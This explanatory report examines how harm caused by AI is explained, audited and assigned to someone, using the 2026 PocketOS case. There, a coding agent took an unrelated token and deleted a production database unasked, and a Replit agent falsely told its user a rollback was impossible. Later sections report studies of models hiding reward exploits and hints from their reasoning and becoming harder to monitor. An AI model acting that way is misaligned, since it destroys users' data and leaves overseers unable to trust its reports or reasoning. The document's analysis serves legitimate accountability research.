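# Explaining, auditing and assigning responsibility for AI systems after harm

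## What do explainability, transparency, auditability and accountability mean?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, a court, regulator or insurer has to find out what the system did, why it did it and who must answer for the result. The terms explainability, transparency, auditability and accountability recur in that work. An organisation can supply any one of the four without the others, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small company's live data. Several of the parties published their own versions of the incident, so it shows the differences between the terms fairly clearly.

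### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data those firms depended on. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. This one was Cursor, a commercial programming tool, reportedly running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

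According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token (a string of characters that authorises a program to give commands to another firm's service), found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume that held the production database and its backups, though nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation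 emails. The newest backup he could recover was three months old.

Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for the company on 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed that Railway's interface had authenticated the command and carried it out, as it would have for an automated script. But he wrote that the backups had only looked unavailable and that Railway had since recovered all the data. Crane had written that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's powers, but Abdelwahab listed several narrower kinds and wrote that this token had the broadest access available. He conceded that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Deletions through Railway's website already took effect only after 48 hours. The older route that the agent used had no such delay, and Railway added one.

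Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was blunter, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token was to blame (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Leib also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported finding no statement from either company when the data was recovered.

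The recovery did not undo the lost weekend, so this still counts as an adverse incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused or contributed to harm.

### The chain of parties

Five sets of people stood between the model and the rental counter.

| Party | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer of the model | How the model was likely to behave when a task went wrong |
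| Cursor | Developer of the agent product | The product's standing instructions, its tools and its approval steps |
| Railway | Cloud provider | Which commands its interface accepted, what each token could do, where backups sat |
| PocketOS | Deployer and user | The task, the project's own rules, and the files (and token) within the agent's reach |
| Car rental firms | Affected customers | None of the above |

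A developer is an organisation that builds a model or a system, and a deployer is one that uses an AI system in its own work. In this case, "developer" covers two firms. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists Cursor as the developer. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) argues that the word is too imprecise for analysing liability, since a model maker, an application company, an integrator and even the customer can each do part of the developing. Brinsa prefers to separate three layers of instruction and permission, belonging to the developer, the deployer and the user. That helps, but Railway doesn't fit obviously into any of these layers. It supplied neither the model nor the agent, yet its interface determined whether one mistaken command would take effect at once.

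The chain is this long because the system acted through tools. If a chatbot had only recommended deleting the volume, an employee would have had to read the advice, believe it and carry it out, and would then have had 48 hours to reconsider on Railway's website. Leung, Zhang and colleagues write in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) that an agent collapses advice, authorisation and execution into one step. An inquiry into harm from bad advice can ask the person who relied on it what they read and why they trusted it, but there is no such witness when an agent with a working token causes the harm. Abdelwahab makes the related point that a person who types a command knows the reason for it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of a task, which can drift. An agent's access therefore matters as much as the model's tendencies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue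 of 487 records, treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority.

Two earlier deletions fit that description. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit wiped SaaStr's production database even though SaaStr's founder had declared a freeze on changes, and in February 2026 a coding agent did the same to the website DataTalks.Club. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares both with PocketOS and finds that in all three cases the instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived because a copy was stored somewhere the agent could not reach.

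### Four terms that come apart

Explainability is how far a person can get a true and usable account of why a system produced a particular output. Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as its purpose, data, tests and limits, to users, regulators or the public. Auditability is how far an outsider can check claims about a system and reconstruct its actions from evidence. Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must answer for an outcome and bear its consequences.

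There was a fair amount of transparency around PocketOS before anything went wrong. Cursor's documentation described guardrails against destructive commands. Railway's documentation included a warning, which Crane quotes, that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane knew which model he had chosen and what rules he had given it. None of this explains why the model chose deletion instead of, say, requesting a new credential.

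Crane believed he had an explanation because he had asked the agent for one. It replied that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had checked nothing, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a confession, "the agent on the record", but it deserves much less weight. A language model asked about its own conduct will produce a plausible answer from the text in its context, and that answer need not match whatever produced the action. The Replit agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but a rollback then restored the data. The PocketOS agent's statement "I guessed" cannot be checked, though other parts of its reply can, such as the rules it quotes, which Crane found consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own. The admission of rule-breaking is also doubtful, because the longer of the two rules in the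 reply forbids destructive *git* commands, which alter a project's code history, and deleting a cloud volume is not one of those.

Auditability failed in a different way. Railway presumably had a record of the request, since it could state that its interface had authenticated it, and Cursor's product had run the session. Outsiders had only two blog posts and some press interviews. They could not settle the main factual dispute between Crane and Railway, which is whether PocketOS saw a choice of narrower tokens when it created this one. Nor could they establish what the agent's instructions were. Leung and colleagues repeat a report that someone had told the agent not to touch production, but neither rule quoted in Crane's post mentions production. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), discussing what appears to be the same case, notes that the public account neither reconstructed nor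 audited the stream of instructions that could reach the agent. The book also describes the backups as unrecoverable, although Railway had recovered the data months earlier.

Such slips are common. Leib's article wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. According to Crane, Cooper's first reaction was that such a deletion should not be possible. Within days, his own engineer explained that the interface had always worked that way. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared 253 records of agent incidents with the most detailed accessible sources and corrected 76 of them, usually in a number, a date or the name of a model. Investigators who start from press coverage should expect similar errors in the basic facts.

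Accountability can be missing even when the explanation is complete. Suppose the agent's account were entirely true: it guessed wrong, and the token let it act on the guess. The rental firms would then know why their Saturday was disrupted, but not who should compensate them. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the responsibility of the model's maker for a later post. Cooper pointed to the customer's AI and the customer's token. The columnist Marie Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, quoted a widely shared verdict that it was all Crane's own fault and called it harsh but "not entirely wrong". Railway restored the data and changed its interface, and Tom's Hardware read its post as admitting some culpability, but a firm that voluntarily repairs damage does not thereby accept a duty to compensate anyone.

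Accountability is also possible without explainability. Strict liability, which does not depend on proof of carelessness, can make a firm pay for harm its system caused even if nobody ever learns why the system caused it.

### What happened, why it happened, who answers

An inquiry into an event like this has to answer three questions, and evidence that settles one of them may be nearly useless for another.

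Investigators can establish what happened from the log, which is the time-stamped record of inputs, actions and outputs made while a system runs, and from the state of whatever the system touched. This is the best-established part of the PocketOS case, because Crane and Railway published the same command and nobody disputes its effect. Leung and colleagues argue that for AI systems a sequence of events is not enough. They distinguish event reconstruction from state reconstruction, which establishes what the system consisted of at the time: the active instructions, the documents it had retrieved, the model version and settings, the tools and credentials it could use, and the approvals that someone gave or that the system never sought. The state matters because two agents can send the same command when one is under a clear prohibition and the other is under none. Crane's post allows only a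 partial reconstruction, because it gives the command, the token's history and the agent's later reply, but not the full instructions or any text that the model wrote before it acted.

"Why did it happen?" can mean two things. It can be a question about the model, asking what led it to choose deletion. The evidence for that is the model itself, its training, and its chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer or action. Or it can be a question about the surroundings: which condition, had it been different, would have spared the data? An investigator can test that by experiment without opening the model at all, and Wang and colleagues have built a method for doing so. They treat an incident report as a causal claim and rebuild the situation offline in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blames and one that differs only in lacking it. They then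 run current models many times in both. For a given model, the effect of hazard H on harm h is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where "do" marks that the experimenter sets the condition instead of merely observing it. If τ is above zero, the report's explanation holds for that model.

The Replit deletion was blamed on software tests that used the same database as the live site. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions that recreated this setup, but in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. For PocketOS, the obvious comparison would be between a token that can delete volumes and one that can only manage domains. Such experiments are run without the company's logs, and they show only that a hazard can produce the harm in today's models, not that it did so in the original incident. They are still much better evidence than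 a confession. They also tend to find mundane causes. Of the 72 incidents in the collection with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, and the agent had missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task.

The last question, who answers for the harm, requires evidence about people and firms. According to Brinsa, an investigator would have to find out whose decision made the situation dangerous and who could have stopped it, then compare what each firm knew with what it told its customers. That evidence is in contracts, product claims, permission settings and internal messages, few of which would appear in even a perfect log of the agent's session. The dispute over tokens affects who is at fault. If Railway clearly offered a narrower token, PocketOS looks careless for creating a broad one and leaving it in a file. If the set-up process steered customers towards full access without warning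 them, as Crane says and Abdelwahab partly concedes, Railway bears a good part of the fault.

The party that gave an AI system its instructions can also differ from the party that granted its access. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when companies had blamed a system for escaping control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. Brinsa, who reports the remark, notes that the PocketOS case complicates it because the agent broke its written rules without exceeding its access. An inquiry focused mainly on the rules would turn to Cursor and Anthropic, whose product did not follow them, while one focused mainly on access would turn to PocketOS and Railway. It is not legally settled which approach should prevail. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*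 (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question.

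## Why can developers often not say why a system acted as it did?

A lender's scorecard might award 30 points for a steady job, 25 for five years without a missed payment and 20 for owning a home, and approve anyone who reaches 50. An applicant who scores 45 can see that they were refused because they have no steady job, which would have raised their total to 75. The scorecard needs no separate explanation, because a clerk or a judge can rework the total on paper, even if they think the points are unfair.

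A large neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic, and its developer can look up every number in the calculation. But there are billions of these numbers, an automatic training process set them, and hardly any corresponds to something a person would recognise as a reason. The developer chose the data and the training method but did not write the rule the model follows. One section of *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), is headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". People who want reasons for such a model's output usually start with a post hoc explanation, an account that a separate method builds afterwards.

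### One decision, two correct explanations

For models that score people, the usual post hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input (income, age, number of past convictions) a number for its share in the result. Many of these methods use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the winnings when they join, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

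In a model the features are the team. A model cannot run with a hole in its input, so an absent feature needs a stand-in value, and the full set of stand-ins is the baseline. Write v(S) for the model's output when the features in the set S take their real values and all the others take their baseline values. If N is the set of all n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

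The factor with the factorials is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

The smallest model in which features interact is f(a,b) = ab. Here a is 1 if an applicant has a steady income, and b is 1 if they have a clean repayment record. The model approves the applicant (output 1) only when both hold. The applicant in this example has both, so the input is (1,1). The two features can be taken in two orders, and each order gets a weight of one half.

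| | Baseline (0,0) | Baseline (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature at its real value | f(0,0) = 0 | f(0,1) = 0 |
| Only a at its real value | f(1,0) = 0 | f(1,1) = 1 |
| Only b at its real value | f(0,1) = 0 | f(0,1) = 0 |
| Both at their real values | f(1,1) = 1 | f(1,1) = 1 |
| Share of a | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 |
| Share of b | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |

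Both columns are correct. With baseline (0,0), the shares explain why this applicant did better than someone with neither a steady income nor a clean record. With baseline (0,1), they explain why the applicant did better than someone with a clean record but no steady income. The clean record gets no credit in the second comparison because both people have it.

The PocketOS deletion has the same structure, since it needed both an agent that sent the command and a token that allowed it. An investigator who treats either the token's broad permissions or the agent's occasional bad commands as background will attribute the whole deletion to the other.

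Real models have no obviously right baseline. SHAP, a widely used tool built on Shapley values, typically averages over the training data, while Integrated Gradients typically compares the input with a single reference, such as an all-black image. Whoever runs the tool chooses the baseline, and after an incident that may well be the party under suspicion. That party can choose a baseline that gives a convenient answer without falsifying anything, so an attribution reported without its baseline is close to useless as evidence.

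### How often explanation methods disagree

An explanation depends on the method used as well as the baseline. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used attribution tools in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

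The researchers then measured the disagreement. They applied six popular methods to models trained on criminal-justice records, credit applications, news stories and photographs. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the input and watch how the output changes. The other four work from gradients, meaning the sensitivity of the output to tiny changes in each input. The simplest of the study's measures, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

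feature agreement = |top-k features of A ∩ top-k features of B| / k

Stricter versions also require each shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign (for or against the outcome), or both.

The criminal-justice records described 4,937 defendants by seven features. Any two lists of five features drawn from seven must share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6 there, and it looked fairly good. Rank correlation, which compares the full orderings, was much worse. It was negative on multiple defendants for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, meaning that the two orderings tended to run in opposite directions. On news stories, where every word is a feature, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both scored the same patches of an image, whereas two gradient methods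 that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods measure different things. How people choose between them is more worrying for an investigation. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction, and in 68% of responses, they rated the pair as mostly or completely disagreeing. Participants who picked a side often did so because of a method's theory or publication date, or because the result matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring which explanation was closer to the model. The first two groups make up the paper's often-repeated figure of 86%, which is weak evidence about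 the whole profession because it describes 12 of 14 people. Still, two expert witnesses could each run a respected tool on the same decision and reach opposite conclusions in good faith, and courts have no agreed test for choosing between them.

### What attributions cannot tell an investigator

Even better feature attribution methods would face mathematical limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that is complete and linear, two properties that users tend to regard as virtues. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if each feature gets the share it would get on its own whenever the features do not interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

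Suppose someone wants to know whether a higher income would have raised or lowered an applicant's score, and has only the attribution to go on. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model lacks it. Both are worst-case figures over all the models in question. If those models are flexible enough, which ordinary neural networks are, then for every complete and linear method

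specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the model has a specificity of 1 − sensitivity, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than the coin.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness fixes the attribution as f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. That number depends on how high the curve is at x compared with its average height. It does not show whether the curve is rising or falling at x, which was the question. For models with many features, the proof keeps the behaviour near x fixed and changes the model far from x until the attribution takes any chosen value. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that more of the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that read near-zero Shapley values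 as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

A worst-case theorem may have little bearing on ordinary models, so the researchers also looked at average cases. For a family of very simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and measured the features' true effects by varying one feature at a time and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at identifying which way to move a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Simpler gradient-based methods and LIME could do better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

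The theorem has exceptions. Most attribution methods correctly describe linear models, including simple scorecards, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. An investigator can also get around the theorem by stating the exact question and running the model many times on altered inputs. For example, changing the income and rerunning the model tests whether income mattered. Wang and colleagues' reruns of agent incidents follow the same principle. This method needs a working copy of the model version that made the decision, which often only the developer has, and a language model may behave differently even on identical input.

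Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem through the model's design. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that a developer can trade it off against other goals. A court would then not face two conflicting charts, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and then shows that attributions to whole groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. In the ab example, income and record treated as one group get full credit under either baseline, though the attribution no longer shows how much each contributed. The developer has to build both approaches into the model, so they do little for an investigator who arrives after the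 harm.

Methods that score each input also suit a model with seven or twenty inputs far better than they suit an agent that has read thousands of words of instructions, code and error messages. A score for each word would hardly explain why the agent deleted a database. For language models, investigators have looked more at the text the model produces.

### Chain of thought as evidence

The PocketOS agent wrote its "confession" after the deletion, in answer to a question. A chain of thought comes before the action, and there is a technical reason to take it more seriously. A language model does only a fixed number of consecutive steps of computation for each piece of text it produces. For a calculation that needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on hard problems the text is part of the computation. This is the core of the argument in *Chain of Thought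 Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that written reasoning can serve as a safety tool, though a fragile one.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, may leave out some of what led to the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers could be fairly sure that the hint was the reason, and they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another test, models learned to exploit flaws in how their answers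 were scored. They did so more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six test environments they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

The experiment is persuasive because the researchers planted the true cause themselves, so they knew what it was. But following a hint takes almost no computation, so the models didn't need to write it down, and the results are weaker evidence about long and difficult tasks. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that the reasoning of most leading models was fairly but not perfectly revealing, and that longer reasoning revealed more.

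A year later that is less reassuring, because models can do much harder work without writing anything down. On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which treats understanding what happened after an incident as one of the purposes of oversight. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models solved problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics is only one kind of task, but the increase is large.

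AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the results don't show how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) had warned in *Loss of Oversight*, based on interviews with experts, that the means of overseeing AI systems would probably erode unless someone acted to protect them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they expected.

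OpenAI's own research suggests that the trend comes from ordinary progress. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without writing when they get better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture also help them do so. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. The researchers call their two measures imperfect proxies, but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. OpenAI has already reported a decline in a released model, Astra. Its documentation, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes Astra's reasoning as containing less incriminating information about its own misbehaviour than that of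 earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that had asked developers to report such changes.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This made the reasoning more revealing in all three of the models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. However, reasoning can predict an output very well and still omit its cause. For example, if a model answers C because of a planted hint but writes only arguments for C, a reader can predict the answer from the reasoning without learning that the hint caused it.

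If an agent wrote that it was about to delete a volume it believed to be production data, investigators have strong evidence of what it was doing, but they can conclude very little from the absence of such a statement. Deleting a volume doesn't require a long calculation, so even a complete chain of thought from the PocketOS session might have left out whatever led the agent to delete the volume.

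### Looking inside the model

The remaining option is to examine the computation itself. Interpretability researchers try to find patterns of internal activity that stand for recognisable concepts and to work out how one pattern leads to another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) demonstrates this in detail. The team built a more readable substitute for parts of a language model, drew a graph of which concepts had contributed to a given answer, and checked the graph by suppressing or swapping concepts in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California, it answered Sacramento.

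The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59, a case that bears directly on agents' confessions. The model used two parallel routes, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. This account was fluent and plausible but did not match the computation they had traced.

Such a trace is about as close as anyone has come to a true account of why a large model produced a particular output, but producing one takes a lot of work. Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent's session can run to tens of thousands of words. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to length,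 which is optimistic, one incident would take thousands of hours. These figures are old for this field. Anthropic has since released software that produces such traces for some open models, and AI systems may by now do part of the reading. But the approach needs access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most commercial systems.

Less demanding methods address narrower questions. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity for one property, such as whether a response is about to be unsafe. Once trained, it needs very little computation per case, but it detects only the property its builders chose and does not show how that property arose. Researchers can also test a single suspicion about a model in commercial use. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal representations connected with recognising a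 scenario as a test. When they suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is valuable evidence about a tendency, but it falls well short of reconstructing one event.

These methods had not replaced written reasoning by late 2026. OpenAI treats monitorability as a core part of its safety arguments and acknowledges that it has relied on chain of thought to provide it. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the company as still building up its investment in alternatives.

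### Should high-stakes decisions use readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. Her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the model on every input could replace it. She recommends using models that people can understand from the start. Rudin disputes the standard objection that such models are less accurate, arguing that this is largely a myth when the data are tables of meaningful features.

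Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. She and her colleagues produced a short list of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida.

The study by Krishna and colleagues offers some independent support for Rudin's claim, although they were not testing it. They trained a logistic regression, which is close to a scorecard, and a neural network on the same tables, and the network did not outperform the simpler model on either of two datasets. Both models were 84% accurate on the COMPAS data, and on German credit applications the logistic regression scored 74% against the network's 70%. The COMPAS models were predicting whether the tool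 had rated a defendant as high or low risk, so the result shows that a simple formula can imitate those ratings as well as a neural network can. It does not measure how well either model predicts crime. The credit test covered only 200 applicants, so the four-point gap amounts to eight people.

Another case that Rudin discusses shows how a readable model could help an injured person. Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with a nearly spotless record, was refused parole after an assessment based on a COMPAS questionnaire that contained an error. He could point to the error but could not show how much it had changed his score, because the formula was a trade secret. With a published scorecard, he could have corrected the entry and added up the points himself. A simple formula would not have helped him if the vendor had kept it secret, so Rudin's remedy works only if the affected person,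 or someone acting for them, can see the model.

People may also miss mistakes in a model they can read. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting errors. A scorecard shows how the points add up, but not whether they are justified. Even so, Rudin has the stronger argument for credit, parole, benefits and similar decisions based on a modest number of recorded facts. A developer who uses a neural network for these decisions should have to show what benefit the extra complexity brings, and a legal right to an explanation would be much easier to satisfy with a model people can read.

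Rudin's argument is weaker when the input is raw data, such as pixels or text. A single pixel or the 400th word of an email means nothing by itself, so there is no short list of meaningful features from which to build a scorecard. Her group has made some progress with images, using networks that support each classification with similar parts of stored examples ("this bird's head looks like that one"). The reader can see the comparison but must still trust the network's measure of similarity.

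No readable model can write software or hold a conversation, so PocketOS could not have replaced its coding agent with a scorecard without giving up what the agent did. But the high-stakes decision in that case was only whether to carry out a command that would destroy a customer's data. A one-line rule such as "hold every volume deletion for 48 hours" could have governed that decision, and Railway already applied this rule to deletions made through its website. Had the rule also covered the agent's command, it would have been obvious why the data survived, even though the agent's reasons for sending the command would have remained unknown.

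## Why do disclosure rules differ from one sector to another?

Suppose a company sells a model that uses a person's records to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. A bank uses the score to predict missed payments, an employer to predict which applicants would soon quit, a hospital to decide which emergency patients can safely wait, and a public benefits office to pick out claims that look wrong. One woman deals with all four and scores 71 each time. The bank and the employer turn her down, the hospital makes her wait five hours, and the benefits office stops her payments.

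The model did much the same thing in each place, and any of the four decisions could end up in court. But what she has a right to be told about the score ranges from a list of specific reasons to nothing, depending on who used it, in which country, and sometimes whether an employee reviewed it properly first.

### The loan

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a civil-rights law of the 1970s, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that writes the detailed rules, defines an acceptable reason in its official commentary. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the lender to name factors that it actually scored, even if their connection with repaying a loan is unclear,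 as with "age of automobile". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons, which brings back the baseline problem of feature attribution. A lender may compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the figures are these:

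| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 38 |
| Repayment record | 10 | 22 | 24 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 5 points short on income and 12 short on repayment, so her repayment record is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 18 short on income and 14 short on repayment, so income is the main reason. With only two factors, she would probably be told about both. But the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant, and in a model with fifty factors, the choice of comparison group can determine which factors she is never told about.

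The CFPB used to be stricter about complex models. In a 2022 circular, it warned lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In a 2023 circular (reproduced by Compliance Alliance), it added that vague or overly broad reasons break the law. The agency withdrew both in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*; Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules*, 2025). The statute and the commentary remain, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they have less guidance on how a regulator would judge their explanations of a neural network's decisions. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, explains how consumer lawyers can still use the circulars in litigation.

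If the bank relied on a credit report, she also gets a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act that gives her credit score and up to four or five factors that lowered it. That list does not replace the reasons for the refusal, so she may receive two explanations of one decision.

An EU lender would have different duties to her. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria whom a phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to more than a formula: the company that produced the assessment had to explain intelligibly how it had actually used her data. The court suggested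 telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A company can work this out by rerunning the model with different data, but not reliably from feature attributions. A new directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, adds a right to an explanation of any automated credit assessment and to human review.

The UK has loosened its version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, firms have been free to automate most significant decisions, as long as they inform the person affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

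### The job

No general federal law requires American employers to tell rejected candidates why they were rejected or that software played a part. The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps in some cases. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* notes that the Act also requires notices after employment and insurance decisions. But it applies only to reports from outside firms, and whether a vendor's hiring score counts as one is disputed. Some cities and states have their own rules. New York City requires employers to give ten business days' notice before using an automated hiring tool, and Illinois has required employers to disclose such use since January 2026.

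The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will go much further from 1 January 2027 by applying one set of duties to lending, hiring, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. After an adverse outcome, the deployer will have 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it, and to explain how the affected person can correct wrong data and seek human review. That person can also ask for the system's name, version number and developer.

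The statute's list does not include reasons, but the attorney general's staff added them in draft rules. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), the draft rules require deployers to disclose the principal reasons for the outcome, and they include examples for particular sectors. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026) adds that deployers would have to reveal any inferences, scores or missing information that led to the decision. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that employers will not be able to use a vendor's tool in Colorado if the vendor cannot produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. Vendors will no doubt produce reasons, but because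 explanation methods often disagree, it will be much harder to tell whether those reasons are true.

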